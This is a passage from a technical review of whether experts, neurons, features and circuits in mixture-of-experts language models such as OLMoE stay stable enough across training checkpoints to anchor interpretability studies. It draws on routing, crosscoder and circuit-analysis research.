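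Consecutive-checkpoint stability has the opposite weakness, because it can hide small changes that add up. If 99 percent of tokens keep their top expert over each of 33 intervals between checkpoints, and the changes are independent, only about 72 percent keep the same expert throughout.

The load shift sets only a lower limit on how many assignments changed, so many routes may have changed even when the shift is small.

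A researcher who wants a fixed reference point could instead use the checkpoint where her tracing begins and measure what share of tokens still go to the same expert at each later checkpoint. She could do this while the model is still training, and the measure would track individual tokens and detect slow drift. She could not use it to predict whether the routes will stay the same.

Very stable routes can also be a sign of failure. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without the load-balancing loss, the first layer initially sent all its tokens to a single expert and later began to use a second. While all tokens go to one expert, routing is perfectly stable on all three measures, but this stability doesn't show how the model divides its work.

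### From one layer to a whole path

Each layer can look stable even if most complete routing paths change. Suppose 95 percent of tokens keep their top expert in each layer between two checkpoints. If changes in different layers are independent, the share of tokens that keep the same top expert in all 16 of OLMoE's layers is

$$0.95^{16}\approx 0.44$$

More than half of the paths have then changed in at least one layer. In OpenMoE, which has only four MoE layers, 81 percent of paths would stay the same, compared with 26 percent in Instella, which has 26 MoE layers.

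The independence assumption makes a large difference. With 5 percent of tokens changing experts in each layer, 95 percent of OLMoE's paths would stay the same if the same tokens changed every time, but only 20 percent would if no token changed in more than one layer.

*Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives some reason to expect a figure above 44 percent. Mouzouni grouped tokens by their top expert in one OLMoE layer and measured how far each group's use of the next layer's experts differed from the average. The largest difference for each pair of layers was between 0.58 and 1.73, out of a maximum of 2. Routes in neighbouring layers are therefore related, so a token that changes experts in one layer is probably more likely to change in the next. The size of the effect is uncertain because the largest difference may come from a group with very few tokens.

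The calculation so far follows only the top expert, but OLMoE uses eight. If each of the eight choices had an independent 95 percent chance of staying the same, all eight would stay the same in one layer for 66 percent of tokens, and in all 16 layers for about 0.1 percent. Complete paths are therefore unlikely to stay fixed in such a model.

A researcher studying a single expert needs stable routes in only one layer. For a circuit that runs through the top experts of three layers, the same assumptions leave 86 percent of tokens usable. But when a token's route changes in a lower layer, the vector that reaches the layers above changes too. An expert in layer 10 can receive the same tokens as before and still get different inputs if they went through different experts in layer 3.

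### Paths that change after the loss has levelled off

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that routing paths in OLMoE keep reorganizing well into pre-training. Grokking is when a model starts to do well on new problems long after its training loss has stopped falling. They looked for grokking at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, using 10,000 training texts and 10,000 benchmark problems in each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

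They call a text "memorized" from the checkpoint at which the model's loss on it becomes low and stays close to its final value. OLMoE trains on its data only about once, so a text can meet this definition before the model has trained on it.

To describe a text's path, they averaged the router's weights over the text's tokens. In each layer, they listed the experts from the highest average weight down until the weights added up to 0.7, and then they joined the lists. They compared two paths by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If one text's list in a layer is 12, 5, 40 and another's is 12, 40, the distance in that layer is 1.

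Early in training, most texts had nearly the same path. The paths grew further apart as the model learned individual texts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the paths in that group became more alike again. Li and colleagues show this for groups whose loss levelled off at steps 125,000 and 245,000, about 10 and 20 percent of the way through training. They interpret this as the model finding shared ways to process related texts.

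They compared different texts at the same checkpoint and did not follow one text's path over time. But the distance between two paths can change only if at least one of the paths changes, so the falling distances show that paths changed after these points.

A path as Li and colleagues define it can change without any token changing experts. If the router puts more weight on the experts it already ranks highest, fewer experts are needed to reach 0.7 and the lists become shorter. Two texts with no experts in common would have a distance of 6 if each list had six entries, but only 4 if each had four. They found the same trend with other thresholds, but this doesn't rule out shorter lists as the cause, because more concentrated weights would shorten the lists at any threshold. The study is therefore good evidence that the router keeps adjusting, but weaker evidence that it sends tokens to different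 experts.

Distances fell most in the early layers, fell less in the deeper ones, and increased in the last layer. This partly agrees with the saturation figures, in which OLMoE's first layer settled much more slowly than the others. Both measures suggest the early layers are poor reference points. The evidence on the last layer is less clear, because later layers do well on saturation. A researcher tracing the LaTeX expert in layer 15 would have to check its routes token by token.

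Li and colleagues also propose using paths to monitor how well a model generalizes, because the average distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four domains. They used only checkpoints from after accuracy began its sustained rise, which left four to six points per domain, judging from the exact values of the rank correlations. Over so few checkpoints, any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly.

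Their second measure, pathway consistency, had similarly high correlations. It averages the router rows that a text uses in one layer, weighted by the router's weights, and compares the result with the next layer's average. (The published formula gives lower values for smoother paths, but the results treat higher values as smoother.) Consistency could rise because the rows moved closer together, even if every token kept its experts, so a rise isn't evidence that routes changed.

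A smaller finding supports the same conclusion as the changing paths. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports that the proportion of OLMoE's experts that were important for ARC, a set of school science questions, increased during training. Someone who identified the important experts early in the run would have missed those that became important later.

### Three phases of load balance

Mouzouni studied how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts, using 20 OLMoE checkpoints and 50 short texts with 673 tokens in total. He treats routing as a congestion game, in which an expert becomes less attractive as more tokens choose it. With *q<sub>i</sub>* as the router's average score for expert *i* and *μ<sub>i</sub>* as the expert's share of the load, the model is

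$$\mu_i\propto\exp(q_i-\gamma\,\mu_i)$$

The coefficient *γ* sets how strongly crowding counts against an expert. Mouzouni estimated it at each checkpoint by finding the value that best fits the observed loads. A higher value means the load is more even than the average scores alone would predict.

Suppose one of two experts has an average score 1 higher than the other. With no congestion, they would receive 73 and 27 percent of the load. *γ* is about 3 if the observed split is 60 to 40, and about 8 if it is 55 to 45.

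| OLMoE checkpoint | *γ*, averaged over layers | Normalized routing entropy (1 = equal use) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | 13.7 | 0.923 |
| Step 35,000 | 36.0 | 0.974 |
| Step 100,000 | 27.2 | 0.970 |
| Step 400,000 | 26.6 | 0.980 |
| Step 750,000 | 15.9 | 0.979 |
| Final model | 8.5 | 0.974 |

Mouzouni divides this history into a surge, when the router learns to balance the load; a stable middle phase; and a relaxation, when it gives up some balance to send tokens to better-suited experts. The rise and fall are much larger than the sampling error, and three other ways of estimating the scores gave the same shape.

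The level of *γ* is less certain. The paper's separate layer-by-layer figures for the finished model average about 18, not 8.5, and four of the 16 layers account for most of that. In the last four layers, *γ* stayed near zero throughout training, so the three phases don't describe the whole model.

Some tokens must have changed experts during the surge, because the entropy rose from 0.923 to 0.974, which requires different loads. During the relaxation, *γ* fell by two thirds between step 400,000 and the end while the entropy barely moved, which doesn't show how many tokens changed experts. The router's average scores could have changed while most of its choices stayed the same, or many tokens could have swapped experts without affecting the totals.

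The study also can't support the claim that experts reorganize while routes stay stable. Mouzouni describes a middle phase in which experts "specialize" while the balance holds steady, which might suggest such reorganization, but the evidence for specialization is that the gap between the highest and lowest average router scores narrowed from 2.41 to 2.25. This gap is a property of the router, and the study did not measure what the experts compute.

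In OpenMoE, by contrast, *γ* was zero at 200, 400 and 600 billion tokens, then rose to 3.3 at 800 billion and 35.6 at 1 trillion. Entropy rose from 0.925 to 0.969 between 600 billion and 1 trillion tokens, so the loads changed after the midpoint of the run. This fits the low correlation of 0.190 that Zhou and colleagues found between the model's first and last load rankings.

These results are hard to reconcile with Xue and colleagues' conclusion that OpenMoE learned its routes near the start of training. But they plotted routes only for selected tokens and mostly in one layer, and those routes could have been stable while others changed. They also changed the data and training objective midway through training, which may have caused some of the later shift in routing.

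### How two studies of OLMoE reached different conclusions

Two studies conflict much more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Wang and colleagues describe a stable core that forms early in OLMoE, while Zhou and colleagues describe neurons that keep reorganizing throughout pre-training.

Wang and colleagues' most stable result, the correlation of 0.97, is for layer profiles, which can stay constant while importance moves freely among the neurons within each layer. It doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings.

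Wang and colleagues' final overlap for neurons was 44.2 percent, which means that only 61 percent of the top neurons carried over from one checkpoint to the next, even at the most stable point of training.

Zhou and colleagues report a median rank correlation of 0.939 between neighbouring checkpoints, which implies about the same amount of change. If the ranks at two checkpoints are related as they would be under a joint normal distribution, this correlation means that the top 1 percent keeps roughly 64 percent of its members. The match with 61 percent is partly luck, since the studies used different scores, texts and intervals. But it shows that "a stable core" and "continuing reorganization" can describe the same rate of turnover.

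Over longer periods, turnover is heavy in Wang and colleagues' own data. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, about 13 percent of the top neurons stayed in the top set. If that figure is an overlap of the same kind, as the stated chance level of 0.4 percent suggests, the share that stayed was 23 percent. Either way, more than three quarters were replaced within 200,000 steps. Far more survived than expected by chance, so there is a persistent core, but it is a minority of the neurons important at any one time.

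#### The effect of the router on neuron scores

Both studies include the router's weight in a neuron's score, so neurons in unselected experts score zero. This can make the top neurons look persistent merely because the router keeps selecting the same experts.

For a single token in OLMoE, the top 1 percent of a layer's neurons must come from the eight selected experts, which hold an eighth of the neurons. Suppose the router picks the same eight experts at two checkpoints, but the importance of the neurons inside them is completely reshuffled. The top 1 percent at the two checkpoints would still share 8 percent of their members, compared with the 1 percent expected without a router. If two of the experts supplied all the top neurons at both checkpoints, the overlap would be 32 percent.

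In six finished models, Zhou and colleagues found that a tenth of the experts in a layer held between 53 and 84 percent of the most important 1 percent of neurons for a domain. Some of the 61 percent overlap in OLMoE could therefore come from settled routes. Settled routes may also explain part of the gap between 44.2 percent in OLMoE and 4.9 percent in OLMo-7B, because OLMo-7B is dense and has no router to raise the overlap of its neurons.

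Zhou and colleagues devised a control that could separate the two effects. It calculates the overlap to expect if each expert contributed the same number of top neurons as it really did, but with the neurons picked at random:

$$O_{\text{count}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_e\frac{c_e^a\,c_e^b}{N}$$

Here *k* is the size of each top set, *N* is the number of neurons in an expert, and *c<sub>e</sub><sup>a</sup>* and *c<sub>e</sub><sup>b</sup>* are the numbers of top neurons that expert *e* contributes to the two sets. If an expert with 1,000 neurons contributes 200 to each set, the two sets would be expected to share 40 of its neurons by chance.

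They used this control to compare two samples of text at the same checkpoint. At every checkpoint, the real overlap was 30 to 56 percentage points higher than the control. The same calculation for two checkpoints would show how much of the overlap Wang and colleagues found comes from particular neurons and how much from the router.

#### Drift over the whole run

If OLMoE's rankings drifted independently in each interval, the correlation between the first rankings and those at the end of pre-training would be about the one-interval correlation raised to the power of 33. The table gives this estimate for both experts and neurons. It uses the mean correlation between neighbouring checkpoints as well as the median, because the observed first-to-last figures are means.

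| Ranking in OLMoE | Neighbouring checkpoints, median | Independent drift, from the median | Independent drift, from the mean | Observed, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons by importance | 0.939 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.337 |
| Experts by summed importance | 0.990 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.433 |

This arithmetic is rough because rank correlations don't multiply exactly, but the two rankings depart from it in opposite directions. The neurons ended up closer to their starting order than independent drift would leave them, perhaps because a stable core of neurons kept the correlation high. The experts ended up further from theirs, which suggests that their small changes tended to continue in the same direction from one checkpoint to the next.

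This slow drift is a serious problem for any study that treats an expert's importance as a fixed reference for measuring its neurons, unless the study covers only a short interval.

Routes and rankings were much steadier after the main phase of pre-training. Zhou and colleagues found correlations of 0.986 for neurons and 0.991 for the experts' loads between 21 and 101 billion tokens of OLMoE's separate second stage. Mouzouni found that *γ* stayed between 9.4 and 10.8 at seven checkpoints from late in training. An expert would be a good reference point during this period, but mainly for studying refinements to mechanisms that already exist.

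### Larger models balanced by learned biases

OLMoE is small by current standards, and it balances the load across its experts with a penalty in the training loss. Many larger models instead add a learned bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. An expert's bias typically goes up by a fixed amount after each training step in which the expert received too few tokens, and down after each step in which it received too many.

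A bias can move a token to a different expert even if neither the token's vector nor the router's weights have changed. Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token and expert B scores 0.60, and A is overloaded while B is underused. If A's bias falls and B's rises by 0.001 per step, the gap of 0.02 shrinks by 0.002 per step, and after 11 steps the token goes to B.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined several released models and found that in some layers of Kimi-K3, the balancing bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70 percent of tokens. It occasionally promotes experts that the router's own scores rank below 400th. Routes in such layers reflect the balancing procedure as well as the geometry of the token vectors, so results about what OLMoE's routes mean may not apply to them.

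Biases don't necessarily make routes unstable, because they may also settle during training. Outside researchers can't easily check whether the biases settle because, as Mouzouni notes, the training checkpoints of larger models such as DeepSeek-MoE are not public.

Jin and colleagues also trained models of about 60 and 180 billion parameters, with 768 experts per layer, eight used per token, and biases to balance the load. In the lower layers, the experts' weights gradually shrank, to about a tenth of the size in healthy layers of the smaller model. Removing all the routed experts from an affected layer hardly changed the model's performance, yet the training loss had fallen normally and the load looked balanced. An expert that does almost nothing could therefore score very well as an anchor on a routing measure.

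They conclude that the first few thousand steps can determine which layers end up with useful experts. They supported this by also training an early MoE layer of the larger model to predict the next token directly for the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps. This prevented the collapse for the rest of training and raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 2.8 points.

This is stronger evidence of early settling than a router saturation curve, because the researchers changed the early phase and observed a lasting effect. However, it concerns whether a layer's experts do useful work, not which tokens each expert receives. The researchers also made their models sparser and narrower than usual to expose collapsed layers, though they report such layers in released models too, including Qwen3.5.

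A researcher using an expert as an anchor in this kind of model would need the biases saved with every checkpoint, since the router's weights alone would not reproduce the routes. She should also remove the expert at each checkpoint and measure the effect on the model's predictions before treating the expert's stable routes as informative.

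## Whether features and circuits can be followed inside one expert

A neuron's importance score measures how much the neuron adds to a layer's output, but not what that addition represents. Features are usually directions that many neurons share, so an expert's neurons can change rank without any change in what the expert computes, and the reverse can also happen. The neuron rankings that Zhou and colleagues tracked therefore don't show whether what the experts compute changed, which is what matters for tracing a mechanism.

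Researchers have followed features directly across the training checkpoints of several dense models. Most features in those models last once they have formed, but the components that carry out a task change more often.

### Ranks and features can change independently

Suppose an expert has two neurons and works on vectors with two coordinates. The first coordinate raises the probability of a closing brace and the second raises the probability of a full stop. The table shows what each neuron adds for one token in a LaTeX formula, written as its activation times its output vector.

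| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | More important neuron | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3 × (1, 0) | 1 × (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) |
| Later checkpoint, if the activations swap | 1 × (1, 0) | 3 × (1, 0) | 2 | (4, 0) |
| Later checkpoint, if the output vectors turn | 3 × (0, 1) | 1 × (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 4) |

If the two neurons swap activations, their ranking reverses, although the expert promotes the closing brace exactly as strongly as before. If their output vectors rotate so that the expert promotes a full stop instead, both neurons keep their scores, because the score uses only the length of each output vector, not its direction.

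The score can also fail to reflect a change in which inputs a neuron responds to. It adds up the neuron's contributions over a whole text, so a neuron that switches from responding to braces to responding to commas could have the same total.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint produces a separate dictionary of features for each, and feature 212 in one has no connection with feature 212 in the next. Features could be matched by direction, but this fails if training has rotated the vectors between checkpoints.

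A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, give each feature *i* a single strength *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) for a token *x*, which all checkpoints share, and a separate direction *d<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>* for each checkpoint *t*. The rebuilt vector at checkpoint *t* is

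$$\hat a^{t}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{t}+b^{t}$$

where *b<sup>t</sup>* is a constant. The crosscoder computes the strengths from the token's vectors at all the checkpoints together, and its training minimizes

$$L(x)=\sum_t\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\left(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert\right)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the real vectors *a<sup>t</sup>*(*x*), and the second is a penalty, with strength *λ*, that roughly counts the features in use. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, any length in its direction there increases both terms, so training shrinks that length almost to zero. The length of *d<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>*, called the decoder norm, therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*.

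For example, a feature might have the directions (0.02, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) at three checkpoints. Their lengths are 0.02, 0.6 and 1. The feature forms between the first two checkpoints, then grows and turns by about 37 degrees between the last two. Doubling all of a feature's strengths and halving all its directions would leave the rebuilt vectors unchanged, so its lengths can be compared across checkpoints but not with those of another feature.

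Ge and colleagues checked their interpretation of the norm by training a simple classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the token's vector whether a feature was active. The classifier's error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. The crosscoder supplied the labels, so the test confirms that the norm tracks how easily a given pattern can be read from the vector, but not that the model uses the pattern.

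A crosscoder identifies a feature by the tokens on which it is active. If a group of neurons stops responding to braces and starts responding to commas, one feature fades and another grows. If all the model's vectors rotate together, each feature's direction rotates with them, but the feature keeps its place in the dictionary. A single feature's rotation is therefore informative only after the researcher estimates and removes the common rotation.

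### What crosscoders found in dense models

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of dense language models with 154 public checkpoints each. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features and were fitted to the middle layers of the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

Some features were present in the random starting weights and slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. Feature directions before and after that step were nearly at right angles, and they turned slowly from then on. Part of this sharp change could be a rotation common to all features, which Ge and colleagues did not separate out.

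Most features that formed during training lasted nearly to the end of the run. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which each feature's norm exceeded 0.3, and for most features this was more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and never disappears reaches only 66 percent, because only 21 of the checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later.

Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000 in the larger model. Features for continuing a repeated pattern appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 21 to 210 billion tokens. Induction heads formed much earlier than this in the models that Olsson and colleagues examined. One possible explanation is that the general ability to copy comes first and the features for particular kinds of repetition come later. If OLMoE follows a similar schedule, its checkpoints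 start early enough to show many of these features forming.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used only two or three checkpoints at a time but measured what each feature does for a task. They studied subject–verb agreement in three dense models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints in the comparison:

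$$\text{RelIE}_i^{t}=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{t}|}{\sum_{s}|\text{IE}_i^{s}|}$$

The indirect effect (IE) is the estimated effect of removing a feature, and the relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total effect across the checkpoints compared. In Pythia-1B, a feature for nouns formed from verbs had RelIE values of 0, 0.18 and 0.82 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Effects of 0, 0.09 and 0.41, for example, would give these shares. RelIE ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helped early in training and hurt by the same amount later would look stable.

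Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The features that mattered early detected word fragments like "-ans" or single words like "woman". Later ones detected whole classes, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept gaining importance between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features that several languages share.

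*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in two small Pythia models formed, died and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than afterwards. By the 1 percent mark, about 50 features with stable histories were largely in place, and removing them did far more damage than removing the same number of other features. By the end of training, 64 percent of all active features had joined a hierarchy built around these 50.

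These results support the idea that coarse structure settles before fine structure, and they make it plausible that features persist even where neuron rankings change. However, they come from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, which are all dense models, so they don't show whether the OLMoE neurons that changed rank still carried the same features.

### Some of the turnover comes from the dictionary

Retraining a sparse autoencoder doesn't always produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both.

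In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears when only the training seed changes. They trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, a small dense model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder's dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders.

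This gives a baseline for comparing separate dictionaries across checkpoints. With such autoencoders, a checkpoint compared with itself would seem to have lost a quarter of its features, so a 25 percent loss between two checkpoints would not be evidence of change.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent.

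| Autoencoder | Average active features | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while JumpReLU keeps each feature that exceeds its own threshold. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues use JumpReLU and those of Bayazit and colleagues use ReLU, which suggests that both have less of this problem than TopK dictionaries would. But Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on single checkpoints, and fitting many checkpoints at once could make the result more or less stable.

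Much of the instability seems to arise because dictionaries can use different axes to describe the same space. Suppose a group of features lies in one plane. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) spans that plane, and so does one with (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The closest match for (1, 0) in the second dictionary has a cosine of only 0.5, so (1, 0) would count as lost. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features concentrate in a region of lower dimension, and that dictionaries from different seeds agree on the region. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features shared a plane, those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always did.

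Removing unstable features also raised GPT-2's prediction error much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. A researcher can therefore limit her claims to features that recur across seeds and still cover most of what the model uses. For features that don't recur, she can still compare the regions they span.

A crosscoder removes the need to match dictionaries between checkpoints, but the features it learns still depend on its random seed. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds and found that all three reconstructed the activations well. Different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so the three may not have found the same features. A more direct control is to train several crosscoders and keep only the features whose histories recur across them.

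Researchers should also repeat the procedure on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this, most stable features disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the remaining features could still score well. Researchers should therefore check that features are reproducible even when their descriptions are convincing.

### Dates also depend on the checkpoints and the output map

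He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They studied the readout, the final matrix that turns a token's vector into a score for each vocabulary item. Each item has its own row in this matrix at every checkpoint, so they could fit one dictionary to all the rows across checkpoints without running any text through the model.

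In Pythia, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. The change peaked in this window for 20 of the 21 fitted dictionaries and in the next window for the other. To estimate how often such a peak would arise by chance, the measures of change were shifted in time relative to each other. The real peak was higher than expected by chance in all three Pythia models.

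The histories of individual features were less robust. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of features peaked early and then decayed, but that share fell to 0.02 percent when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. OLMoE's first checkpoint is at step 5,000, so a crosscoder fitted to OLMoE could miss a whole class of short-lived features and make the model's development look smoother than it was.

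The readout also affects how researchers date mechanisms. If *h* is the token's vector and *w* is the readout row for a word, the word's score is *h* · *w*, and its change between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta(h\cdot w)=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The score can therefore rise because the vector changed, the readout changed, or both. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are". If the same vector goes through the readout from the end of training, "are" scores higher. In Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance.

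He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the gap between what the vectors contained and what the model expressed closed sooner, and the final loss changed little.

The method for the LaTeX expert measures how much expert 17 raises the probability of a closing brace, so it has this ambiguity too. The ambiguity would matter most for OLMoE's first few checkpoints. The Pythia window ends at about 3.4 billion tokens, before OLMoE's first checkpoint, but the same share of OLMoE's training would cover roughly steps 5,000 to 13,000. A researcher could guard against this by also training a classifier at each checkpoint to recognise, from the expert's output alone, whether a brace should close.

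### Fitting a crosscoder to a single expert

Bayazit and colleagues describe their approach as independent of architecture, but applying it inside an expert requires choices that don't arise in a dense model.

The crosscoder needs a vector for every token at every checkpoint, but an expert produces vectors only for the tokens it receives. Suppose expert 17 receives all the tokens with a certain feature late in training but only half of them early on. If the researcher enters zeros for the tokens it didn't receive, the direction that minimizes the squared error at the early checkpoint is half as long as it should be. The feature would then seem to grow during training even if the expert treated each token the same way throughout.

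Keeping only the tokens that go to the expert at every checkpoint avoids this, and settled routes help most here. Since the researcher has the expert's weights, she could also run it on tokens that the router sent elsewhere. That would show how the expert responds to them, but training may never have shaped that response.

The amount of text needed is manageable. An OLMoE expert receives one token in eight on average, so collecting 400 million tokens for one expert, as many as Bayazit and colleagues used, would require at least 3.2 billion tokens of text, and more if routes changed. Ge and colleagues fitted 32 checkpoints at once, nearly as many as OLMoE's 34.

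The researcher also has to choose whether to fit features to the expert's activations or to its output. In the two-neuron example, the activations go from (3, 1) to (1, 3) when the neurons swap. A feature fitted to the activations would turn by about 53 degrees, while one fitted to the output wouldn't turn at all. When the output vectors turn instead, the activations stay the same and the output turns by 90 degrees. Fitting features to both would therefore distinguish a change in which neurons carry a feature from a change in what the expert contributes.

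A version of the weight-based method might also work, because an expert's neurons keep their positions throughout a training run, just as vocabulary items do in the readout. One OLMoE layer has 65,536 expert neurons, so their output vectors would give the dictionary plenty of rows. The dictionary would describe the neurons' outputs without depending on routing, but it wouldn't show when the neurons are active.

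### Circuits that keep their algorithm and change their parts

The clearest evidence that a mechanism can outlast its components comes from attention heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

The main example is the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, called name-mover heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

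In Pythia-160M, individual heads gained and lost these roles while the model's performance on the tasks hardly changed. One head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function near the end of training, just as a head in a higher layer gained it.

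To test whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. For each one, they divided the effect of disabling the heads responsible by the effect of disabling everything that could have done the same job. If disabling the name-mover and copy-suppression heads lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by 7 units, and disabling everything that could have done their job lowers it by 10, the score is 70 percent. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly constant, generally above 50 percent, with the last step above 70 percent.

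This is good evidence for a persistent algorithm on one simple task, tested with 70 sentences in one family of models. The score of 50 percent also means that other processes might have changed. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm.

Later work broadly agrees. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that three features in turn contributed most to verb agreement in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". One marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow a noun, and the other two mark where such phrases end. So features can replace one another within a task, even though most last. Circuits were more stable in research on factual knowledge that Kendiukhov describes. Models that continued pre-training first formed a rough circuit for new facts, then its connections stabilized and further training refined the computation.

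He and colleagues point out that some of the head scores in Tigges and colleagues' study pass through the readout, so early emergence dates may partly reflect when the readout developed. This is a concern for heads that seemed to emerge at 2 to 8 billion tokens, but it is much less likely to explain why a head lost its role at 30 billion.

Tigges and colleagues detected the persistent algorithm because they searched each checkpoint for heads with the right function. Had they followed only the layer 4 head, they would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism broke down at 30 billion tokens, and someone who follows only expert 17 could make the same mistake.

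### Mechanisms that span attention and several experts

Each OLMoE token uses eight experts in a layer, and any of them can contribute to the same feature. If *d* is the feature's direction in the layer's output, the total contribution divides exactly among the experts:

$$d\cdot\text{MoE}(x)=\sum_e p^e(x)\;d\cdot E_e(x)$$

Here *p<sup>e</sup>*(*x*) is the router's weight for expert *e*, and *E<sub>e</sub>*(*x*) is the expert's output. Suppose expert 17 contributes 3 units towards the closing brace and expert 40 contributes 1, and at a later checkpoint expert 17 contributes 1 and expert 40 contributes 3. Someone tracking only expert 17 would conclude that the mechanism was weakening, although the layer still contributes 4 units. This could happen even if the token took the same route at both checkpoints.

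It therefore makes sense to define the feature on the output of the whole layer, with a crosscoder fitted to all tokens, and then use the equation to see which experts produce it. The first step doesn't need settled routes, but they help in the second by ruling out that an expert's share fell only because the router stopped selecting it.

Closing a brace also depends on attention, which carries forward the information that an earlier brace is still open. One head might supply that information early in training and another later. Expert 17 would then receive the same tokens and might do the same work, even though the circuit below it had changed. To detect such a change, the researcher would have to search again for the relevant heads at each checkpoint and measure each head's effect on the expert.

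Activation patching can measure an attention head's effect, but in an MoE model the patch can also change the routes in the layers above. Researchers can run each test twice, once with routing allowed to change and once with the original routes and router weights held fixed. The fixed run measures the head's effect through the original experts' computation. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that depends on a change in routing.

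## What happens inside experts when routing is fixed by design

In most MoE models, the router and the experts learn together, so an expert can change because it receives different tokens. Fixing the routes before training rules this out. Theory and experiments indicate that an expert can still change a great deal when its routing is fixed. But the experiments mostly measure prediction error, and a direct test would require moving an expert from one checkpoint to another.

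### Two functions learned along one path

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out how learning proceeds along fixed paths in gated deep linear networks. Each path from input to output is a chain of matrix multiplications, and a gate opens or closes the path for each input. The gates come with the training data, so learning can't alter them. The network as a whole can still compute nonlinear functions because different inputs use different paths.

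An expert with a fixed route resembles one of these paths because one matrix reads the token's vector and another writes the output, though the expert also has a nonlinear step between them.

Learning along a path depends on how its inputs correlate with the desired outputs and with each other, counting only the inputs for which the path is open. Under certain conditions, these correlations split into independent modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction. For example, a mode could link "a brace is open" to "a closing brace comes next".

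For a single mode, *s* is the correlation between the input and the desired output, *d* is the variance of the input, and *a* is how strongly the path currently links the two. This strength is the product of two weights, one from each matrix. If the two weights start out equal, gradient descent changes the strength at the rate

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-d\,a)$$

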